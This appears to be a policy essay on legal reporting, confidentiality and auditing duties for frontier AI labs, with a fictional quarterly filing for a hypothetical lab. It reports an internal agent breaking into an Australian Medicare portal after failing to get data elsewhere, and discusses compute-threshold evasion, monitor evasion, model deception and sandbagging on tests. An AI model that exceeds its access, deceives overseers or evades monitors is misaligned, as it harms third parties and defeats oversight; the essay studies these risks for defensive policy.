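Listed investors and suppliers sometimes mention a private lab in their own filings, as SpaceX did with Anthropic's computing contract. But they have to disclose only what matters to their own shareholders, and a $140 million contract is tiny for a large cloud company. A Form D shows that a lab has raised money, which could help a regulator decide whom to ask. The regulator could require every AI company that has raised more than $1 billion to give a signed answer on whether it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. For a lab as well funded as the example lab, this would be cheaper than monitoring any hardware.

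### Split runs, hardware abroad and false alarms

A lab could spread its training over several providers so that no single one sees a run above the threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up bank deposits to avoid reports on large transactions. Splitting a run has become easier because newer training methods let groups of chips work separately and exchange updates only occasionally. The machines in INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run conducted over the internet, exchanged updates once every 38 minutes. Providers would find it hard to recognise a split run without sharing information with one another.

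If a lab simply splits its run among several providers, a regulator can respond by setting a lower reporting threshold and adding up the providers' reports itself. Suppose each provider must report any customer whose chips could in theory perform 5 × 10^25 operations in a year. If the example lab divided its run equally among four providers, each would supply chips capable of about 6 × 10^25 operations and have to report the lab. The lab could rent under different company names, so providers would also have to find out who owns their largest customers. The lower threshold would also cover many companies that are not training frontier models, because about 1,600 H100s running all year would reach it.

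A more determined lab could split a training run across many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if the methods for doing this continue to scale. By 2025, though, start-ups had used such methods across continents only to train models of up to 10 billion parameters, which is small for a frontier model.

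Parshall studied how to find clusters of AI chips from electricity data, starting with clusters of 16 H100s. A cluster with its own meter stands out because it draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing. A cluster that shares a large factory's meter is much harder to find, and the government would have to inspect buildings to find it. The example lab would need 1,875 sites of 16 chips each to hold its 30,000 chips, which is far too much trouble for a company with 50 staff that only wants to avoid paperwork.

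*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests further measures against hidden training, including limits on the memory of unmonitored clusters, checks by internet providers for suspicious traffic, and searches by intelligence agencies. These might make sense for a ban on dangerous models, but they would be out of proportion for a law that only requires labs to report.

Foreign hardware is a more realistic gap. The lab could rent from a provider with no US business, and an American reporting rule would be hard to apply to that provider. Heim and colleagues suggest that allied governments collect reports on customers based in their own countries and share some of the information. Until they do, the regulator would have to rely on the lab's own duty to register, which can apply wherever the lab trains its models.

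A provider may also have reasons not to report honestly. If it owns part of the lab, both companies gain when the lab moves quickly and quietly. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny of such partnerships.

Honest providers will still raise false alarms. Heim and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which software identified types of AI work correctly 95% of the time from the hardware's behavior alone. If 200 customers pass the reporting threshold and five of them are training frontier models, software that is wrong 5% of the time will flag about ten of the other 195, twice as many as the real cases. It may also do worse outside the laboratory, where customers use more varied hardware and some may disguise their work. A flag should therefore lead to a question for the customer, with no penalty or loss of service until the regulator has an answer.

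### Objections on privacy and cost

When BIS first asked for comments on identity checks in 2021, many respondents expected substantial compliance costs. Some thought criminals would easily evade the checks. Others wanted any rule to fit European and Californian privacy law, or warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. BIS replied that it would adjust the requirements to a provider's size and risk, and exempt providers with good security programmes.

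These objections are strongest against a rule that requires checks on every foreign customer, like the BIS proposal. A rule for frontier training would cover far fewer companies, and their providers already know most of them well from negotiating contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. These companies would also find it harder to switch providers, since few anywhere can supply 30,000 advanced chips.

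The worry about government access is harder to answer. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used foreign intelligence powers to access more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Customers might reasonably fear that a reporting channel built for AI oversight would later serve other purposes. The paper suggests that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect privacy but defeat the method for catching runs split across providers, because a provider that sees only a quarter of a run would have no grounds for suspicion.

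Routine reports are probably worth the intrusion if they contain only the customer's name and owners, the type of chip and the hours used. The law could prohibit other agencies from using the reports and require the regulator to delete any that turn out not to be useful. Even these facts are commercially sensitive, because a rival could use them to work out when a lab's next model would be ready. But the lab's cloud provider already has them, and some providers build competing models.

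BIS estimated that developers would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with its 2024 rule, including time spent answering questions about security and testing. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly 0.3% of the working time of a 50-person lab. The estimate does not cover cloud providers. They already have the billing records, so most of their extra work would come from classifying what customers do and following up on alarms. A rule could spare them that work by requiring only the totals and leaving the regulator to question the lab.

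## Setting what the lab reports, when and to whom

A cloud provider's records could reveal that the example lab had trained a very large model, but only the lab knows what the model can do, what staff use it for and what has gone wrong. A drafter has to decide which of these facts the lab must report, how often and to whom. Existing laws let the lab decide much of this.

### What SB 53 asks for

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer produces three regular documents.

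| Document | Contents | Timing | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the developer sets and tests risk thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights, handles incidents and manages internal use | Yearly review, with changes published within 30 days | Public |
| Release report | Basic facts about the model, summaries of risk assessments and their results, and the role of outside evaluators | On release | Public |
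| Internal-use summary | A summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The framework describes how a lab decides whether a model is too dangerous to use, but not what the lab decided about a particular model. The release report contains results, but the example lab would not have to produce one.

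The remaining requirement is the internal-use summary, but the California Legislature did not specify what it should contain. If the example lab counted as large under the law, it could write that it had assessed its model in March and found the risk acceptable. In a quarter without an assessment, it might have nothing to send, although it would still have to follow its own framework.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the RAISE Act, is just as vague about the summary. But New York's regulator could issue a template under its power to add requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, that power covers publication as well as reporting. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set the format of reports.

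### Four groups of facts about internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions that could fill such a template, grouped into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The questions cover any model that does "privileged tasks" inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the lab's core systems. This includes models that are also on sale, so a lab could not end its internal reporting by selling access to a few customers.

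On capabilities, a lab would give its model's scores on a few public tests of AI research and programming, and explain how the model relates to any it has released. It would also state how much of the computing it uses to run models goes to internal ones. Outsiders could then follow how quickly the lab was automating AI research. The main risk is that rivals could too. Computing figures can reveal a new training run long before release, and news that one lab had moved most of its chips to internal research might push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would let labs publish relative figures or delay publication briefly, and give the most sensitive numbers only to regulators or trusted outsiders.

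The usage questions cover which tasks the model does, how long it works alone (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the lab's training systems a human expert reviews. The answers indicate how much damage a mistake could do before anyone noticed. A lab might object that the answers reveal how it operates, and that a low figure for human review looks bad. Charnock and colleagues think general descriptions would protect most trade secrets, but they concede that a regulator may still dislike what it reads. That is hardly a reason to leave the questions out, since finding worrying practices is part of the regulator's job.

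Descriptions of safety mitigations reassure outsiders and help experts find weaknesses that staff have missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But a thief could use the same descriptions to plan an attack, and a misaligned model could use them to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues therefore say that a lab can usually publish its methods of training a model to behave well safely, but should share details of the monitors that catch misbehavior only with trusted outsiders, through secure channels.

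Governance covers who may use the model, which uses the lab forbids, how staff report problems and how often the lab reviews its rules. In a lab of 50 people, a few might control a very powerful system without anyone outside knowing. Specific facts help outsiders judge how careful a lab is. For example, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for misalignment before letting staff use it widely. But a lab that has to publish what it finds might avoid examining its own practices too closely. It might also point to a more careless rival as a reason not to improve.

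If answering everything is too much, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the lab monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards does it use?
- What proportion of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

This list needs adapting for a lab with no product. The example lab has no public model, so it would have to compare its model with the best that other companies have released. The share of its computing that goes to internal models would always be 100%, so a regulator would learn nothing from that figure. Charnock and colleagues expect reports after the first to take fairly little work for developers that already publish model cards (descriptions of released models) and test results. The example lab has published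 neither, so its first few reports would probably take more work.

### Quarterly reports and milestones

Companies that report to the SEC file a 10-K each year, a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters, and an 8-K when important events occur. A safety law could follow this pattern by requiring a yearly framework, a quarterly report on internal use, and prompt reports of incidents.

Safety reports are harder to compare and check than financial filings. Accounting rules define revenue, so investors can compare one quarter with the last and one company with another. No equivalent standard exists for how dangerous a model is, and a lab can change its tests between quarters. SEC filings also go onto a public website where analysts, journalists and rivals look for mistakes, while a confidential safety report may have only one or two readers in a government office.

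A quarter is also a long time in AI development. On 30,000 B200s, the example lab could finish its training run in about 43 days and start using the model between two quarterly reports. SB 53 lets a developer choose a different reasonable schedule just by informing the state. In New York and under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator has to agree to the change.

Charnock and colleagues would require a report every 90 days, or sooner if a lab's use of internal models changes significantly. To make "significantly" more concrete, they cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that a lab report whenever something invalidates its published safety case. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A large jump in capability would call for a full report, while after a quarter with little change the lab could mostly confirm that its earlier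 argument still held. But the lab itself would judge whether the argument still held, and it would have an interest in concluding that it did.

Fixed milestones leave less to the lab's judgement.

| Milestone | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a run expected to pass 10^26 operations | Has a clear date that a cloud provider can confirm | Indicates little about danger, and would reveal the lab's plans if published |
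| First internal use | Comes before the model has much influence on the lab's research | Testing can turn into everyday use gradually |
| Model crosses a capability threshold | Closest to the actual danger | Depends on the lab running good tests |

A law could tie the date of first internal use to specific events, such as the first time the model can change training code or works for more than an hour without supervision. It could also require capability tests at the end of training and every 90 days afterwards, so that a lab could not avoid reporting a crossed threshold by not testing. A short notice would be enough for the first two milestones, but a lab should file a full report when a model crosses a threshold. SB 53 makes large developers define such thresholds in their frameworks, but it does not clearly require them to tell anyone when an unreleased model crosses one.

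### How quickly to report an incident

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. The RAISE and FRONTIER Acts allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three have a 24-hour limit for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The EU's Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

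According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed California's 15-day limit, but the legislature secured the shorter one. The federal bill also has a shorter deadline than its earlier draft, which allowed 15 days according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill's sponsors intend it to displace the state rules on incident reporting. If it passed, a lab would have only the federal deadline to meet.

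What triggers the reporting deadline may matter more than how long the deadline is. Under SB 53, the deadline runs from when a lab discovers an incident, so a lab that is still investigating can argue that it has not yet discovered one. If the deadline instead runs from when the lab reasonably believes an incident has occurred, the lab has to report what it knows so far and can amend the report later. The initial report need not take long, since California asks only for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

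But the reporting deadline applies only if the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident. In California and New York, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. If thieves copied the example lab's model and nobody was hurt, the lab would normally not have to tell either state. The FRONTIER Act removes the injury condition from both categories.

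All three texts also cover harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### The Medicare portal breach

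In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes the incident using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it hacked into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

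According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the access happened "during internal training and evaluation". A reporting duty that began only at a model's release would not have covered it.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

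| Law or bill | Time limit | Deadline, counting from 12 August | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | No |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | No, and it was not yet in force |
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 15 August | Possibly, if it had been law |

SB 53 was in force, but the breach does not fit its definition of a reportable incident. Nobody stole the model's weights, no injuries were reported, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The published accounts also do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, so its shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference.

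Under the FRONTIER Act, reporting would depend on whether there was a "loss of control", which the bill does not define. An agent that hacks a government server while doing ordinary research has arguably escaped its developer's control. OpenAI could reply that it was able to stop the agent at any time but had not noticed what it was doing. A drafter could avoid this dispute by listing unauthorised access to other people's computers as a reportable incident.

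Another House bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, might also have applied. PYMNTS reports that it would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. The bill's exact definitions would determine whether an attack on an outside portal counts.

If the breach had counted, these deadlines would have required OpenAI to report it two to four weeks before its email. OpenAI apologised for the delay (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account. A reasonable-belief test would not have allowed it to wait for the investigation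 to finish.

But no reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days between the breach and 12 August, because a company cannot report something it has not noticed. To shorten that period, a law would have to require labs to monitor their agents and review the records promptly.

The American laws also would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia. Developers report to a US regulator, which might not pass the information on. California's law lets officials send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments or victims. Services Australia would have benefited more from a duty to notify the owner of an affected system directly, through a contact that staff check around the clock.

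### Who gets to read the reports

California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its Public Records Act, which otherwise lets people request government documents. New York has a similar exemption, but it seems to cite the wrong section of the law. It covers internal-use risk reports made under section 1421, while section 1422 requires labs to submit the summaries. A newspaper could cite the apparent mistake when requesting a summary, but it would probably lose because the law also provides for labs to submit the summaries confidentially.

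The only exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act in the U.S. House of Representatives text covers material from the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that would assess the largest developers. Incident reports and internal-use summaries have no exemption of their own. The Act's existing protection for confidential commercial information would probably cover much of their content, but a lab could not be sure that it would cover every safety finding.

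The public will get yearly reports with anonymous, combined information about incidents, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The federal bill provides for similar reports, also from 2028. There are so few frontier developers that a report vague enough to hide which one had an incident may be too vague to teach the others much.

Labs have good reasons to want more confidentiality than most companies get. A government office that held details of every lab's monitoring systems would be an attractive target for spies. A small lab with a single research idea also has more to fear from competitors. OpenAI can describe one of its many projects without revealing much about the rest, but the example lab has only one model, so almost any technical detail might help a rival work out the idea its investors paid for.

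Some large labs do publish sensitive information voluntarily. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model before releasing it. But these companies have customers whose trust they need, so their willingness to publish is weak evidence that a lab with no customers could publish similar information without much burden.

Complete confidentiality also prevents outside researchers from finding out when a regulator misreads a report or decides not to act on it. Charnock and colleagues recommend two versions, a general one for the public and a detailed one for regulators or trusted evaluators. This is a reasonable compromise, but its value depends on how much the lab can leave out of the public version.

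### Redactions and trade secrets

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must explain and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Neither law requires it to send that version to the state.

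Hattingh's *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025) warns that exceptions like these can leave a report with little useful content. Information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and it is valuable because competitors don't have it. That can include test methods, failed experiments and even the fact that a lab has achieved a particular capability. If a lab invents a cheap safety test that a rival could copy once it knew the basic idea, the lab could lawfully remove the whole test from its public report. It could also remove embarrassing passages that are only arguably trade secrets, if nobody can challenge the redactions.

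Hattingh wrote about four state bills before SB 53 and the RAISE Act were final, but neither law includes a procedure for challenging redactions. The example lab could argue that its model's existence is a trade secret.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter in one way, since a developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions. But the developer could redact information to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". A safety framework largely describes such mechanisms, so a lab could use this exception to remove most of the document. For IVO reports, the bill allows redactions only as far as reasonably necessary, and federal or participating state officials can ask the Under Secretary to review any that seem too broad. The same rules would work for safety frameworks and release reports.

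Hattingh recommends barring labs from withholding trade secrets that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, although labs could still redact the information on security grounds. Hattingh would also require labs to submit their redactions, with reasons, to the state's attorney general, who could object, hear the lab's response and have the lab publish a corrected version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims, and members of the public can ask it to do so.

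A legislature should settle these rules early because it may be expensive to withdraw a promise of secrecy later. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. As Hattingh explains, the amendment protected data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but not data it submitted after a new law had withdrawn that promise. In 2002 a federal appeals court extended this protection to cigarette ingredients, even though there was no explicit promise of secrecy, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret. If a law made every quarterly safety report permanently confidential, a later legislature might have to compensate labs before publishing old ones. A drafter can reduce that risk by stating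 from the start which items will become public and when.

### A quarterly filing for the example lab

Suppose the example lab counts as a large frontier developer, as it would under a test based on spending or money raised. The following fictional filing covers January to March 2028.

| Item | This quarter | Previous quarter | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models held | 1, unreleased | 1, unreleased | Public |
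| Total training operations | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Confidential |
| AI spending | $150 million | $130 million | Confidential |
| Main uses | Research code, experiments, training data | Research code, experiments | Public |
| Longest unsupervised run | 9 hours | 2 hours | Confidential |
| Changes the model made to training code | 2,400 | 1,000 | Confidential |
| Share of those changes that a person reviewed | 65% | 80% | Confidential |
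| Programming score compared with the best released model | 4 points higher | 3 points lower | Confidential |
| Lab's own risk thresholds crossed | Hacking, 9 February | None | Public |
| Safeguards | Activity logs, automated monitor, restricted internet | Same | Public |
| Behaviours that make the lab stop an agent | Disabling logs, copying weights | Same | Confidential |
| Staged attacks that the monitor caught | 170 of 200 | 184 of 200 | Confidential |
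| Staff with access to the model | 38 of 50 | 31 of 50 | Confidential |
| Critical safety incidents | 0 | 0 | Public |
| Other unauthorised actions by agents | 3 | 1 | Number public, details confidential |
| Frontier training runs planned in the next six months | 1, starting in May | 0 | Confidential |

The law would prohibit the lab from redacting the public items as trade secrets. Otherwise the lab could remove the entry about hacking, which is probably the most important one for outsiders. The public version would still be short, but people would know that the lab had an unreleased frontier model, was using it to produce training data, and had found that it crossed the lab's own threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The public knows less than this about SSI's models.

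The regulator could see from the confidential version that supervision was weakening while the model did more. Unreviewed changes to training code rose from 200 to 840, and the monitor's success rate against staged attacks fell from 92% to 85%. If the monitor were no worse, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The lab might have a good explanation, such as harder attacks, but the regulator would have good reason to ask. The regulator could also check the run planned for May against later reports from cloud providers.

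The regulator could not conclude from these figures that the model was safe. The figures all come from the lab, so unless outsiders check them, they are only as reliable as the lab's records and honesty. Staged attacks also reveal little about methods the staff have not thought of, and a model that deliberately did badly on capability tests might cross a threshold without anyone knowing.

A lab may report zero incidents in good faith and still be wrong. If OpenAI had filed a report like this in July 2026, covering April to June, it would have left out the Medicare breach, which it had not yet discovered. The law should therefore require labs to correct earlier filings when they discover something new.

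## Having outsiders check the reports

In its quarterly filing, the example lab reported that its monitor had caught 170 of 200 staged attacks and that a person had reviewed 65% of the model's changes to training code. The regulator cannot confirm either figure from outside. Researchers who doubt what OpenAI or Anthropic publishes can at least buy access to the models and test them, but the example lab sells nothing they could test. An auditor would see only what the lab chose or was legally required to show.

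Even when a model is on sale, testing it reveals only part of the risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. OpenAI's staff, for instance, saw an alert weeks before the break-in came to light and let the evaluation continue. An auditor would learn of such a decision from internal records and interviews, not from testing the model.

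### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a lab kept the commitments in its own safety framework, while an adequacy assessment checks whether the framework is good enough.

Suppose the example lab promises in its framework to suspend its agents if the monitor misses more than 30% of staged attacks. The monitor missed 15% last quarter, so a compliance auditor would find nothing wrong. Someone assessing whether the framework is adequate might ask why the lab would tolerate missing 30% of attacks by a model that had just crossed its threshold for dangerous hacking ability.

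Compliance is easier to assess than adequacy because the framework provides the standard, but assessing only compliance rewards a lab for promising little. Business customers might leave a lab over a weak framework, but the example lab has none. Assessing adequacy avoids that problem but needs a standard from outside the framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found no generally accepted set of criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI.

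The FRONTIER Act would treat precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This standard would be difficult to apply to a lab that hopes to build superintelligence. If the lab expects its research to cure most diseases, it could claim benefits large enough to justify almost any risk.

### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit

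Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with its published framework. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

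The developer must give the auditor timely access to the staff, systems and records that the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

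A developer must publish its first framework and hire its first auditor by the same deadline, so the auditor may have very little compliance to examine in the first audit.

The record-keeping rule has a more serious problem for an unreleased model. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as one of its frontier models "is deployed, plus 5 years". Because the example lab has never deployed one, a regulator could argue that it must still keep the report for five years, but the lab could reply that the period never began and that it can delete the report immediately. Replacing "deployed" with "held or used" would settle this.

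### Licensed assessors for the largest developers

The bill adds an assessment of adequacy for very large frontier developers, those above its higher thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Each must hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The assessment explicitly covers internal use as well as released models.

An IVO needs a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, it must explain how it would test a developer's precautions and prescribe corrective action, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the IVO loses that independence or its methods become obsolete. The IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry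 out.

The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It can impose security rules only if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. The process then runs as follows:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before the government sees it.
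2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it has responded, or will respond, to any recommended corrective action.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

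If the IVO concludes between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must file a supplement within seven days. It must alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the alert could lead to an emergency order. For less urgent problems, the bill requires the developer to respond to the recommendations but leaves the question of when the developer must follow them to later regulations.

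The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits. If a model that an IVO has assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion of property could not sue the IVO at all.

There is a reasonable case for this immunity, because a small nonprofit could never pay for a catastrophe, and few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it removes a reason to be careful. An IVO could still lose its licence, but only if the Under Secretary notices poor work. A cap on damages would preserve some financial pressure without making the job impossible. The bill gives compliance auditors no such immunity.

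With no revenue, the example lab would face neither kind of check. Even if Congress deleted the revenue conditions, the lab would need only the compliance audit, because the adequacy review applies at $10 billion in spending and the lab has raised only $8 billion in total. A high threshold makes some sense while few organisations can do these assessments. But the example lab's framework probably needs an adequacy review more than a larger company's does, because no customers or outside researchers are examining how its model behaves.

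### Audit requirements in the states

California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. To meet opponents' concerns, California legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also replaced public risk assessments of internal models with confidential summaries, so the public lost both the assessments of unreleased models and the outside check on them.

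As first drafted, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire auditors to verify their compliance and to send yearly reports to the state's attorney general. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California's expert working group had also recommended third-party audits, and MultiState expects safety advocates to keep pushing for them. For now, California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, but not to hire any.

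Illinois does require an audit, but only of large developers, so the example lab owes none under any of the three laws.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some companies have let evaluators in without a law requiring it. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

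The right to redact mattered three weeks later, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

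METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know roughly what evidence they cannot see.

OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

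The assignments at OpenAI are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors, including during internal use. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception.

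Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

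Money is probably less of a problem for METR. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is unlikely to need any one lab's fees. But it does need a lab's permission to get access. A lab that publishes little and has no customers has less reason to agree, and the example lab could decline.

Outside evaluators with access to a company can assess it without waiting for a model release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases. The companies approved which private information METR could publish. A law could require the same access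 and periodic assessments without giving companies that control over publication.

### How much an audit can detect

An auditor who spends three weeks with a model can offer much less certainty than one who spends years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference explicit.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
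|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, testing the model through an interface and relying heavily on the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Hidden models, and practices that differ from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, plus logs, documents and staff interviews | Carelessness, and test results chosen to look good | Hidden training runs and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
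| AAL-3 | Years, with full access and extensive continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

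Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. They count METR's 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports among the first AAL-1 audits. METR drew on unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

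The cost figures are loose guesses, and some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. But even if an AAL-2 audit cost the example lab $3 million, three times the estimate, that would be 0.6% of the $500 million it spends on AI in an average year.

At AAL-1, an auditor normally learns little about the company beyond the one system it examines. Brundage and colleagues make an exception for a company whose business is almost entirely that system. The example lab comes close to that, so an AAL-1 audit would reveal more about it than about OpenAI. The auditor would still need to ask about other versions of the model, because staff might use one with fewer safeguards or more tools than the version the lab provided for testing.

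AAL-1 and AAL-2 leave open the possibility that the lab has secretly trained a second model. The regulator could partly close that gap by giving the auditor the cloud providers' reports. If the providers supplied enough chips for 3 × 10^26 operations and the lab reported 1.4 × 10^26, the auditor would know to ask about the rest. Idle chips and failed experiments might account for the difference, and the lab should have records of both.

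A shortage of auditors may be harder to overcome than the cost. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI safety at the end of 2025. A legislature that required AAL-3 immediately might get hurried work from people without the right skills. It could instead require AAL-2 at first and let the regulator raise the level as more auditors became available.

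### When the audited company pays

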